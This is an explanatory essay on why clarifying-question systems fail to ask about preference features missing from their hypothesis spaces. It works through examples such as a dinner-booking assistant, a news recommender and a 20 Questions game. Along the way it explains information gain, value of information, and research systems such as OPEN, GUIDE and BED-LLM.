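# Why Clarifying-Question Systems Miss Features They Do Not Represent

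## What a question-asking system can and cannot ask about

A clarifying question is one that a system asks a person before acting, to learn what that person wants. Recommenders, chatbots and household robots all ask them, because requests leave things out. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a booking agent to find a flight to London. The request doesn't mention budget, departure time or layovers, and even a more capable agent would have to ask about them.

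Many clarifying-question systems start with a set of possibilities for what a person wants and pick the question that best distinguishes between them. This works well when the set includes what the person wants. If the person cares about something that none of the possibilities mention, a question about it would not help distinguish between them, so the system has no basis for choosing that question. The system can then finish its questions with high confidence in a wrong answer.

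### Features, rewards and hypotheses

A feature is an aspect of a situation or outcome that a person may care about, such as the price of a meal, the noise in a room or the distance between a robot's arm and a laptop. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how well they fit what the person wants. The usual form is a weighted sum of features:

R(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x)

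Here x is an outcome, φᵢ(x) is the amount of feature i in it, and the weight wᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature. The weight is zero if they are indifferent to the feature and negative if they dislike it. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) uses such a sum over ten features to predict which news articles a reader will choose. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses one for the movements of a robot arm, written as a quantity to minimise, which only flips the sign.

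The system starts with the features and has to learn the weights. Each setting of the weights is one hypothesis about the person, and the hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses the system can represent. The prior is the probabilities the system gives these hypotheses before it receives any answers. After each answer, the system uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the answer well and lower the rest.

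A missing feature is one that the person cares about but no hypothesis includes. In the formula, every hypothesis gives it a weight of zero. Tracking uncertainty carefully does not help because, as Bobu and colleagues point out, the system only estimates which of its hypotheses is right, not whether any of them is. A richer model leaves fewer gaps, but they add that even complex models are not guaranteed to cover everything.

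### How a system scores a question

The standard score for a question is its expected information gain: how much the question should reduce the system's uncertainty, computed from the system's own hypotheses. The idea goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. It measures uncertainty as entropy, written H, which is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possibilities. A certainty has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin 1 bit, and four equally likely options 2 bits. In the form that Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, apply to language models, the gain from a question is:

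gain = H(y) − average of H(y | h)

The letter y is the person's answer, and h is a hypothesis about what the person wants. H(y) is how unsure the system is about the answer, and H(y | h) is how unsure it would still be if it knew h was true. The average weights each hypothesis by its current probability, and subtracting it from H(y) leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing what the person wants. A good question is therefore one whose answer the system cannot predict now but could predict if it knew the right hypothesis.

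Everything on the right-hand side comes from the hypotheses. What the person actually wants appears nowhere in the calculation.

### Booking a dinner

An assistant that books restaurants might represent only two features, cost and distance. It starts by assuming that each has a 0.5 probability of mattering to the user, independently of the other. This gives four hypotheses (both matter, only cost, only distance, neither), each with probability 0.25, for a total of 2 bits of uncertainty. The user also needs a quiet room, but none of the four hypotheses includes noise.

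Half of the probability is on hypotheses that predict a "yes" to "does cost matter to you?" and half is on hypotheses that predict a "no", so H(y) is 1 bit. The answer is certain under each hypothesis, so the second term is 0 and the expected information gain is 1 bit. The same holds for distance.

The question "do you need a quiet room?" is outside the assistant's features, so the assistant has to assume how likely each answer is. The question scores 0 whenever all four hypotheses share the same assumption. If each predicts a no with certainty, H(y) and the average of H(y | h) are both 0. If each gives yes and no even odds, both terms are 1 bit, because knowing how the user feels about cost and distance doesn't help predict the answer about noise.

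| Question | H(y) | Average H(y) given h | Gain in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does cost matter? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does distance matter? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quiet room? (all hypotheses predict no) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet room? (all hypotheses predict even odds) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The assistant asks about cost and distance, and the user says that both matter. One hypothesis now has probability 1, so the uncertainty has dropped from 2 bits to 0 and every further question scores 0. The assistant books the cheap, loud place around the corner, and its scoring gives no sign of a problem.

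Even if the user mentioned noise unprompted, the assistant might not be able to use this fact, the one it needed, because it has no way to represent it. Under the even-odds assumption, all four hypotheses predict the remark equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged.

A missing feature can also distort the questions the assistant asks. Suppose it offers a choice between a cheap restaurant nearby and a more expensive one across town. The user picks the expensive one because it is quiet, but the assistant can explain the choice only by cost and distance, so it concludes that the user cares about neither. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes the general problem that, when the model used to calculate expected information gain is wrong, the calculation may favour questions that look highly informative under the model but do not provide the expected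 information.

The dinner assistant eventually runs out of questions, but Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* that a system can also keep asking forever without discovering what its hypotheses leave out. In their example, the system can run experiment A, which gives noisy readings of an unknown quantity θ, or experiment B, whose readings centre on 0 under every hypothesis the system considers, whatever the value of θ. In fact, B's readings centre on another number. After n runs of A, one more run has an expected information gain of ½ log(1 + vₙ/σ²), where vₙ is the remaining variance in the system's estimate of θ and σ² is the variance of the noise. This gain shrinks with every run but never reaches 0, while the system's expected gain from B is exactly 0. A system that always chooses the most informative next step therefore repeats A indefinitely, growing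 more confident about θ but never running B, which would expose its mistake.

The proof covers systems that look one step ahead and never explore. A system that occasionally picked an experiment at random would eventually run B, and Ma and colleagues build some exploration into their own method. Random questions would not be enough for the dinner assistant, because it would also need a way to represent the answers.

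### Rare features and absent ones

Suppose the designer adds noise level to the assistant's features and gives it a 0.05 probability of mattering, since few diners need a quiet room. There are now eight hypotheses, and they differ on whether noise matters. H(y) for the noise question is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits. The second term is 0, so this is also the question's information gain, which is less than a third of the gain from asking about cost or distance. An assistant that can ask only two questions, or that stops when no question would gain at least half a bit, will still not ask about noise.

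This ranking leaves out how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, an ordinary, noisy room causes a loss of 100 for a user who needs quiet and none for other users, while a quiet room always causes a loss of 10. Without asking, the assistant does best to book an ordinary room, because the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with 10 for a quiet room. If it asks first, it can book a quiet room only for the one user in twenty who needs it, which lowers the expected loss to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The question reduces the expected loss by 4.5, so it is worth asking whenever the interruption causes the user a smaller loss than that. If a wrong guess about distance causes a loss of 2, guessing has an expected loss of 1, so the distance question reduces the expected loss by only 1, although it yields more than three times as much information.

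In decision theory, a question's value of information is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. Dong and colleagues compute this for language models and subtract a penalty for asking. Their system asks the question with the highest net value and acts once no question has a positive net value. They tested it on an animal-guessing game, where a correct guess earned 1, and on medical diagnosis, where a correct answer earned 10, with the same penalty of 0.05 per question. On the diagnoses, it kept asking for several rounds after a rule based on confidence alone had stopped.

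High stakes can make a question about a rare feature worth asking, but not a question about a feature the assistant doesn't represent. Write p for the probability that the user needs quiet. As long as p is no more than 0.1, asking about noise reduces the expected loss by 90p. If an interruption carries a penalty of 1, the question is worth asking down to a p of about 0.011, where its information gain is only 0.09 bits. At p = 0 the question has no benefit, even if the penalty for a noisy room rises from 100 to a million, because the assistant multiplies that penalty by zero. The method of Dong and colleagues has the same limit. It weighs stakes across a given set of candidates (100 animals, 15 diseases), and their experiments use predefined actions and questions.

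A system can give everything a little probability only if someone first specifies what "everything" contains. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which studies agents that revise their causal models, rightly distinguishes knowing which models are left out from knowing only that something is. An agent can shift a small probability onto omitted models only if it knows which ones they are. Otherwise it has only a catch-all hypothesis such as "something else matters", which makes no prediction about noise and so gives no reason to ask about noise over any other topic. At most, the catch-all could justify an open question like "is there anything else?"

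### Four ways to miss what matters

The user sees only that the system never asked. At least four different faults can cause this, and they need different repairs.

The system may not represent the feature, just as the original assistant did not represent noise. A better scoring rule won't fix that. Someone has to add the feature, or the system has to detect that its hypotheses explain the person poorly.

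The feature may be present but judged unlikely. Here a better prior helps, and so does weighing the stakes.

A feature may also be represented but poorly taught, meaning that the system has learned little about it from the person's input. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot represents distance to the laptop, but it cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to that distance or was too busy to control it. In the paper's model, a feature's influence on a demonstration is the product of how much the person cares about it and how closely they attended to it. When attention is near zero, the demonstrations are about equally likely however much the person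 cares, so more demonstrations of the same sort do not resolve the ambiguity. Standard methods treat the variation as evidence that the feature hardly matters. The robot can resolve the ambiguity by asking about the laptop, but only because it already represents distance to the laptop as a feature.

Finally, the system may recognise that a request is ambiguous and still not ask. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten language models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked outright whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged the ambiguous ones correctly, often 60–80% of the time, but they generally answered the same questions when given them without that prompt. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, asked a clarifying question in at most about 5% of the ambiguous cases. The recognition figure somewhat overstates the models' ability,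 since many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. All ten models are old (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 are among them), but newer models ask only a little more. On information-seeking tasks in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for users who leave some requirements unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%.

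### "Cannot" and "does not"

A system with an explicit list of hypotheses strictly cannot ask about a feature it does not represent. The gain from such a question is exactly 0, and more computing power or a longer conversation will not change that. If the system also builds its questions out of its features, it cannot even form the question.

A language model can in principle ask any question, including one about noise. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model gives every sequence of words some probability above zero, unless the software that samples from it cuts off the unlikely ones. In practice, the paper counts only outcomes whose probability is not negligible, and the same standard makes sense here. If a model would ask a question only once in a million conversations, then for the user it effectively cannot ask it. There is no sharp line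 between questions that rare and questions the model asks every time.

The same paper separates world ambiguity, which covers all the valid readings of a request, from model ambiguity, which covers only the readings that a particular model represents and can act on. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?", which has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. For a model that represents only the later film, the question has one reading and needs no clarification. Larger models tended to represent more of the valid answers, but even the strongest one tested fell well short of the full set on average.

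Systems can also miss facts that they are able to ask about. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks in which an operator holds facts that the model needs, such as that one vehicle has to be back at the depot by 10:00. They paired many of these facts with a twin, a fact of the same form about another object, such as a different vehicle's return time, that leaves the best plan unchanged. A model that can ask about one vehicle can ask about the other, so nothing is missing in the sense of the dinner example. Yet the three models that asked questions regularly, including GPT-6.1 Sol, mostly asked about the wrong things. They uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. On the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and still learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

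*Asking but Missing* (2026) found that when models went on to get a data request wrong, most of the questions they had asked were on target. The number of necessary decisions those questions covered varied considerably, and the models with the most accurate questions tended to cover fewer.

Some systems combine the two designs. A language model lists the features, and a formula then chooses among questions about them. The news recommender of Handa and colleagues works this way. The model could have listed almost anything, but once the list is fixed, the system cannot ask about a feature the model left out, just as the dinner assistant could not ask about noise.

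When a language model is used on its own, its behavior often doesn't reveal why it fails to ask about a feature. A model that books a thousand dinners without mentioning noise may give the idea a negligible probability, or it may have the idea available and not act on it. A simple check is to ask the model directly what else a diner might care about. If it mentions noise immediately, the feature was available, and the model's habit of not asking is what needs to be fixed.

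## A news recommender with ten fixed features

Handa and colleagues named their news recommender OPEN, for Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language. Older Bayesian systems needed a designer to define the features in advance, which is hard for something as varied as news. In OPEN, GPT-4 defines the features. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the study's scores are out of date, but other researchers were still extending the design in September 2026.

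### From a list to a prediction

OPEN works in six steps.

1. GPT-4 writes a list of features. The prompt requests ten "binary topics" that may affect which article a user chooses, with breadth preferred to depth. The list that participants saw covered politics, technology, health, business, sports, arts, travel, food, science and the environment, and education and careers.
2. GPT-4 also ranks the features by importance, and the ranking sets the prior. The weight of every feature starts as a bell curve centred on 0, so the system presumes neither liking nor dislike. The curve is wider for features near the top of the ranking, where OPEN expects readers to differ more.
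3. The system picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain. Each option combines two features, for example an article on science and travel against one on politics and food.
4. GPT-4 puts the comparison into plain English and invents a sample headline and a one-sentence description for each option.
5. The user picks an option and the system updates its belief, which it stores as a collection of "personas", each a complete set of ten weights. Personas that predicted the answer well gain influence, and the system draws a fresh collection based on them.
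6. To predict a choice between two real articles, GPT-4 scores each article on the ten features, and the system averages over the personas to find which article the user is more likely to prefer.

The width of each bell curve in step 2 is proportional to 1.2 − 0.12i, where i is the feature's place in the ranking. If i starts at 0, the first feature's curve is ten times as wide as the tenth's. If i starts at 1, the tenth feature's curve has a width of 0, and every persona ignores that feature as if it were missing.

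The wording of the prompt also matters, because GPT-4 would not list an article's length, tone or difficulty when asked for topics. It could probably have named all three in answer to a broader prompt.

### 990 questions about the same ten features

Each option combines two of the ten features, so there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 options and 45 × 44 / 2 = 990 pairs of different options. In 360 of these pairs, the options share a feature, which adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out, leaving a comparison between two single features. There are only 45 such comparisons, and each appears in eight of the 360 pairs. Adding the 630 pairs with no shared feature gives the model 675 distinct questions.

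OPEN can ask about far more pairs than anyone could judge in a few minutes, and its scoring helps it choose well among them. But all of these pairs involve the same ten features. An eleventh feature would add 495 pairs, and OPEN cannot ask about any of those.

A reader might want short articles and have no strong feelings about topics. OPEN's questions never include length, but the reader still has to choose between, for example, an article on sports and food and one on politics and science. They might pick the first, guessing that it will be a quicker read.

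A simplified calculation shows how the system interprets this. Suppose it has only two personas. One gives sports and food a weight of 1 each and everything else 0, and the other gives 0 to everything. OPEN computes the probability that a persona prefers option a to option b as

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b)))

where R is the weighted sum of features. The first persona picks the sports and food article with probability 0.88, the second with probability 0.5. If the two personas start out equally likely, one answer raises the first to 64%, and five answers of the same kind raise it to 94%. The system is now nearly sure that it has found a fan of sports and food. Between a 6,000-word profile of a cyclist and a 300-word report on a vote in parliament, it predicts the profile, and the reader takes the report.

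The invented samples can mislead the system in a similar way. If GPT-4 illustrates the food option with a headline about quick dinners, the reader may respond to the word "quick", and the system attributes the response to food. A reader who sees no connection between topic and length would answer more or less at random, so the weights would stay near 0 and the system would treat the reader as indifferent.

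### Forty readers per condition

Handa and colleagues recruited between 39 and 48 people for each condition through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person answered questions for five minutes and then chose one New York Times article from each of 15 pairs. A system's score was its gain in accuracy at predicting these choices since the start of the conversation, added up over the conversation, so systems that learned early scored higher.

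OPEN's Bayesian model made better predictions from answers to OPEN's questions than from answers to pairwise questions that GPT-4 wrote without any calculation. The model also predicted choices better than GPT-4 did from the same questions and answers. People conveyed their preferences much more accurately with the plain-English wording than when they had to interpret the raw lists of feature values.

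The comparison with open-ended questions is harder to interpret. The open-ended questions followed GATE, an earlier method in which a language model questions people freely. When GPT-4 made the predictions, these questions did far better than pairwise ones, including OPEN's. The full OPEN system did better still, but it used a better predictor, a Bayesian model that cannot take free text as input. The study therefore does not show how well free answers would do with an equally good predictor. They were also the only answers in which a reader could have mentioned a missing feature.

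Volunteering the information might not have helped. One participant complained that the open-ended chatbot ignored much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'", and another said it kept repeating the same question. Both problems appear in the transcripts.

Handa and colleagues did not measure how many wrong predictions came from missing features. A wrong prediction could also come from a badly estimated weight or from GPT-4 misjudging an article. The test also could not have revealed a missed preference for short articles, because participants saw only headlines and opening lines. The closest evidence comes from two survey questions about how well the conversation had covered what mattered to participants. For GPT-4's own pairwise questions, the ratings were high before participants saw the test articles and significantly lower afterwards. Participants seem to have noticed gaps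 only once they saw real articles.

The paper lists the fixed feature space among its limitations. It proposes that a later system could look for new features as its uncertainty increases, choosing ones that better explain the user's answers.

### Would a better model write a better list?

*ChatGPT vs. Experts* (Simon and Siebert, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini's lists of objectives for six policy and business decisions with lists that decision analysts had published. Most of the model's lists had 20 items but still omitted important objectives. Its list for evacuating large buildings omitted the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives, and its lists for automated driving omitted speed and comfort. The median completeness score was 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 7. Only the list for military energy policy was nearly complete, and the experts had drawn their own objectives for that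 decision from public documents that the model had probably seen.

A longer prompt that demanded completeness raised the completeness score in two of the six cases and lowered it in one. Adding brainstorming advice and an expert critique made the lists shorter and less repetitive, but in the two cases tested, completeness rose from 3 to 4 in one and fell from 5 to 4.5 in the other. The main findings broadly held for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2, which are all old models now.

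People don't write complete lists either. Ralph Keeney, the decision analyst behind the evacuation list, told Simon and Siebert that the model's versions were "better than most individuals could create". In experiments by Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant to them, and rated the omitted ones almost as important as those they had listed. So an incomplete list from a model can still remind someone of a feature they forgot.

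Newer models also leave gaps. In *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 wrote 15 criteria for choosing an office printer, which covered 59.1% of the passages in customer reviews. A procurement manager who had advised on the design looked through the uncovered passages and found a cluster of complaints about clogged print heads. He or she added printhead reliability as a criterion, and the top two printers swapped places. After 13 rounds of changes, coverage had reached 68.3%. Some of the remaining passages were irrelevant to the decision, so full coverage was not the goal.

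Reviews are useful because they come from outside the model, but they omit features too. In a second case, about Paris hotels for a business trip, another adviser deleted four of GPT-5.2's criteria, including the distance to meetings, because no review mentioned them. Deleting that criterion looks like a mistake, since hotel reviewers can't know where someone else's meetings are, and it removed a feature that the model had included.

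### Adding features during the conversation

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extends OPEN so that the list can grow as the user talks. The system, also called GUIDE, recommends investment portfolios and scores them on dimensions such as risk tolerance. Each dimension combines several measured features from a catalogue, such as volatility or fees. When the user mentions something that no existing dimension covers, the language model can propose a new one. The system spends at least its first two turns looking for dimensions and keeps proposing new ones in the background after that.

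The proposal must pass three checks: it must map onto features in the catalogue, cover a feature or direction that the existing dimensions do not, and contain no features that strongly conflict. If a news catalogue recorded word counts, a system like this could add "brevity" for a reader who likes short articles. Without word counts, the proposal would fail the first check. The developer could still see the rejected idea in the log and add the missing data later, which OPEN does not offer.

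Tiwari and colleagues tested the system on 75 portfolios and five simulated investors with hidden preferences. They measured regret, or how much worse the recommended portfolio was for the investor than the best one available. They also ran OPEN with GPT-5.4-mini writing the ten features. The table gives average regret over 50 runs per investor.

| System | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
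| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| GUIDE, pairwise questions, no new dimensions | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| GUIDE, pairwise questions, new dimensions | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE, several question types | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

The cleanest comparison is between the systems in the middle two rows, because only the second can add dimensions. At turn 5, its regret was less than a fifth of the first system's. The benefit varied between investors. Being able to add dimensions raised the share of initial regret removed per turn from 1.4% to 24.4% for an investor who cared about sustainability, but only from 6.3% to 7.5% for a conservative retiree. For a mid-career investor, the versions that could not add dimensions settled on wrong weights for diversification. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the full system's late rise in regret to a different cause, competition between its question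 types.

This is good evidence that a system can recover features missing from its working list. It doesn't test whether a system can recover features missing from the catalogue, because the simulated investors' preferences depended only on features in the catalogue. OPEN's poor result is also hard to attribute only to which features it used, because all ten were yes-or-no properties, which discard differences of degree between portfolios.

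Corrections can also supply new features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that revises its features from what a person says, then estimates the weights from what the person demonstrates. The same split would suit a news recommender, because a reader who says "too long" names the missing feature, while a choice between two headlines shows only which one the reader preferred.

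However, the person has to know what to say. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they imagined buying. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before they could state a preference. Examples were enough in 85% of the cases where people requested them, and explanations in 75%, although any written preference counted as a success. The researchers then built simulated shoppers that learn about features this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its shopper found the right item 94.3% of the time when the model knew all the preferences from the start, but 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in conversation in any product category.

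### When to look for a new feature

Rising uncertainty, the trigger that Handa and colleagues suggested, would not help the reader who likes short articles. As long as that reader's choices correlate with topics, the system becomes more certain with every answer.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, use a better signal. They compare the best rule in the current set with a catch-all predictor that only counts past outcomes for each input. The evidence against the current set is the catch-all's log score minus the best rule's. If the current set contains the true rule, the probability that this evidence ever reaches log(1/α) is at most α. With natural logarithms, a system that waits for a value of 3 will raise a false alarm at most about 5% of the time. If the set lacks the true rule, the evidence keeps growing. The signal still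 depends on the questions, because a news system would have to offer short and long articles on the same topics before a topic-based rule began to fail.

Even strong evidence doesn't settle whether a search for new features is worth its cost. In their simplest version, expanding the set now is worth

H × (pΔ − (1 − p)δ) − c

Here H is the number of predictions still to come and p is the probability that the larger set is needed. Δ is the loss per prediction from not expanding when the larger set is needed, δ is the loss per prediction from expanding when it isn't, and c is the one-off loss from expanding. Suppose p is 0.5, Δ is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and c is 1. The expected benefit is then 0.075 per prediction before subtracting c, so expanding is worthwhile for a reader who will see a hundred more recommendations but not for one who will see ten.

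Li and colleagues also tested whether language models make this decision well, using an artificial task in which the models learned rules from labelled numbers. When the models saw only the past observations, the costs and the number of rounds left, they made the same decision whatever the evidence, even where the failures had already changed their predictions. Three models that reasoned at length weighed the benefit sensibly against the cost and the remaining rounds, but only when the researchers told them the size of the benefit. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

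## Hypotheses sampled from a language model

OPEN's features stay fixed once GPT-4 has listed them. In BED-LLM, the method of Choudhury and colleagues, a language model instead writes a small pool of guesses about what the person has in mind and adds new ones after every answer. A possibility missing at the first question can therefore appear by the fifth, depending on what the model tends to write and which questions the system has asked so far.

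### Fifteen candidates at a time

The main test is 20 Questions, a game in which a player has to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or thing with up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Each turn has five steps:

1. The model reads the conversation so far and lists candidates that fit it. The system aims for at least 15, and the prompt asks for variety.
2. The model checks each candidate against every earlier answer. If it thinks the candidate would have produced that answer with a probability below 0.2, the system drops the candidate. Candidates from the previous turn stay if they fit the latest answer. If too few remain, the model lists more, for up to three rounds.
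3. The system gives every remaining candidate the same probability.
4. The model sees the pool and proposes 15 questions that would split it into roughly equal parts.
5. The system calculates the expected information gain of each question from the pool and asks the best one. If only one candidate is left, it asks "Is it …?"

The equal weights in step 3 replace the model's own probabilities, which Choudhury and colleagues found to be heavily overconfident. When they drew 200 separate guesses at a celebrity after two answers, most of the guesses repeated a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. Asking for a whole list at once avoids the repeats. Equal weighting then gives van Gogh and an obscure painter the same probability if both are on the list, but a painter who isn't on it still has a probability of zero.

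The filter in step 2 matters because models list candidates that contradict earlier answers. After learning that a person was male, GPT-4o-mini still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. GPT-4o identified 93 of 100 animals with the full method, 25 without the filter, and 45 with only a prompt to ask good questions.

Choudhury and colleagues note that the questions in step 4, which are written to split the pool, can overfit to it. Such questions may separate the 15 listed candidates well but be of little use for the many others that fit the answers.

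A larger pool of candidates might not change the ranking of questions much. In one game, the researchers ranked five questions by expected information gain and got the same order with 10 candidates as with 85. But the same model wrote all 85, so we can't tell from this result how the order would change if the pool included what the model leaves out.

### A unicorn among the horses

Suppose the hidden thing is a unicorn. The answers so far show that it is an animal, has four legs and is bigger than a person. The pool has eight candidates instead of 15 to keep the arithmetic short, and the unicorn isn't one of them.

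| Question | Candidates that predict yes | Candidates that predict no | Gain in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it have a horn or horns? | yak, bison, wildebeest, rhinoceros | horse, camel, elephant, polar bear | 1 |
| Do people ride it? | horse, camel, elephant, yak | bison, wildebeest, rhinoceros, polar bear | 1 |
| Is it mythical? | none | all eight | 0 |

If the system asks about horns, the answer is yes and the system drops half of the pool. The model then has to list more large, four-legged animals with horns. It soon runs out of obvious ones, so it has a fair chance of listing the unicorn. Once the unicorn is one of eight candidates, asking "is it mythical?" gains 0.54 bits. The unicorn stays in the pool as long as the model's own answers about it match the answers given.

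If the system asks about riding instead, the answer is again yes (people ride unicorns in stories), and the model refills the pool with other mounts. Suppose the next question is whether the animal has a mane. The answer eliminates the yak, which was the last candidate with horns. Every remaining candidate resembles a horse, so asking about horns would now gain 0 bits, just like asking about myths. The system therefore has no reason to ask about either of the two features that distinguish a unicorn from a horse. For now, both are missing in the same sense as noise was for the dinner assistant, even though the model can describe a unicorn accurately.

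The system eventually asks "Is it a horse?" and the answer is no. The system adds that answer to the conversation, and the next list has to contain something other than a horse that has a mane and that people ride. In 20 Questions, a wrong guess uses up one question and shows that the pool was wrong. A recommender with the wrong hypothesis about a customer usually gets no such correction before it acts.

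The chance of including the target also depends on the number of turns. If each new list had an independent 10% chance of including it, at least one list would do so 88% of the time over 20 lists and 41% of the time over five. With a 1% chance per list, the figure for 20 lists would be only 18%. Real lists are not independent, because the same model writes them from nearly the same conversation, so a target missing from one list is probably more likely to be missing from the next.

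Renewing the pool this way breaks Bayes' rule, under which a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero whatever the answers are. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use a similar pool in *From Prompts to Posteriors* and call the new candidates "crucial", because without them the model could never consider anything its first list omitted.

### Results in 20 Questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested six older models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, on 100 targets in each of three categories. The table gives the percentage of targets identified, averaged over the models. The "even split" method uses the same kind of sampled and filtered pool, but treats each candidate's answer to a question as certain and asks the question that divides the pool most evenly.

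| Category | Direct prompting | Even split | BED-LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 35.8 | 74.5 | 85.5 |
| Celebrities | 28.2 | 52.2 | 74.3 |
| Things | 27.0 | 39.7 | 52.3 |

BED-LLM's reported average gain over direct prompting is 37.4 percentage points, slightly less than the 40.4 that these results imply. The gain persisted when a different model answered the questions.

Much of the improvement comes from having a pool, since the even split already doubles the success rate on animals. The full formula improves results further because it also gives a low score to questions whose answers would be unpredictable even if the system knew the target.

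BED-LLM gained about 50 points on animals but only 25 on things, a category that ranges from clothing to professions and mythical creatures. Fifteen candidates cover less of a category this wide, so targets missing from the candidates may explain part of the difference. The items in this category may also be harder to tell apart.

### How often was the target in the pool?

Choudhury and colleagues don't report how often the pool contained the target, but their results imply a minimum. The system's guesses come almost entirely from the pool, so nearly every target it identified must have been there. For GPT-4o, that means the pool contained roughly 93 of the 100 animals, 86 of the celebrities and 64 of the things, at least by the end of the game. Some of the other 36 things may never have entered the pool, the filter may have removed others, and some may still have been among several remaining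 candidates when the questions ran out.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, came closer to measuring how often the sampled candidates omit the target. Their method is a version of the even split, with 20 sampled candidates and five proposed questions. They found that weighting the candidates equally worked better than using the model's own probabilities. After each answer in a game about animals, the model sampled ten guesses and ranked them. The target scored 10 if it ranked first and 0 if it was absent. The share of zeros would be almost exactly the omission rate, but the main results report only averages, which combine absent targets with badly ranked ones.

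Their other checks are encouraging for ordinary targets. They compiled a separate list of 500 animals and counted how many still fitted the answers after each of the first six questions. Questions chosen with the help of 20 candidates left fewer animals than questions the model wrote without sampling any. So a question that splits the pool usually splits the animals outside it too. But this result is an average over 500 animals, so we can infer little from it about unusual ones. Asking the model for a "diverse, and representative" set also raised a measure of diversity, from 0.46 to 0.57 with 10 candidates but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with 30.

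*MiRD* (2026), a study of question answering, separates two risks that a success rate combines. Let a be the probability that the samples contain no acceptable answer, and b the probability that a later selection step discards every acceptable answer when there was one. The total risk is then

a + (1 − a)b

If a is 20% and b is 10%, the total is 28%. A perfect filter would reduce it only to 20%.

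Work with a fixed list of candidates shows how large b can be. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 Questions with 111 possible targets. An earlier method, Uncertainty of Thoughts, removes a candidate as soon as one answer contradicts it, and it succeeded in 60.4% of games. *CA-BED* then softened the model's estimates by replacing P, the probability of an answer given a candidate, with 0.7P + 0.3, so a contradiction multiplies a candidate's weight by 0.3 instead of 0. It also let the system stop once a candidate reached a probability of 0.8, because the softened estimates almost never produce complete certainty. Success rose to 90.1%, and the average game grew from 7.2 to 12.8 questions.

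Softening keeps candidates that the system would otherwise have discarded too early. It can't recover a candidate that was never listed, because a candidate that starts at zero stays at zero when multiplied by 0.3. Listing the right answer doesn't guarantee that the system will find it, either. In murder mysteries with five named suspects, the full method of Arnould and colleagues identified the murderer in only 46.0% of cases.

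The risk a is harder to measure, because someone has to know all the valid hypotheses. *HypoSpace* (2025), a benchmark for hypothesis generation, uses problems whose valid hypotheses its designers can list in full, and counts how many of them a model's samples cover. Nobody can write such a list for a person's preferences. In 20 Questions, the researchers know the target, so they could easily check whether every pool contains it.

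Success rates are lower in more practical tasks where the system isn't given a list of possible answers. In one test in *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025), the system started with five possibilities drawn from a description of the problem and updated them during the conversation. It solved 37.5% of medical cases and 28.8% of troubleshooting cases, compared with 29.8% and 17.0% for direct prompting. These rates also don't distinguish failures where the correct answer was missing from the possibilities from failures where the system discarded it.

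### Five options for a film

Choudhury and colleagues also used BED-LLM to recommend films. OpenAI's o3 model wrote 200 taste profiles, each a paragraph based on a real user's film ratings. A second model, the answerer, played the user described in each profile. The questioner kept a pool of about five guessed profiles. At each of five turns, it compared eight possible questions and asked one. Every question had five options, the last of which was "none of the above". After each answer, the questioner recommended ten films and the answerer rated them from 1 to 5 based on the hidden profile.

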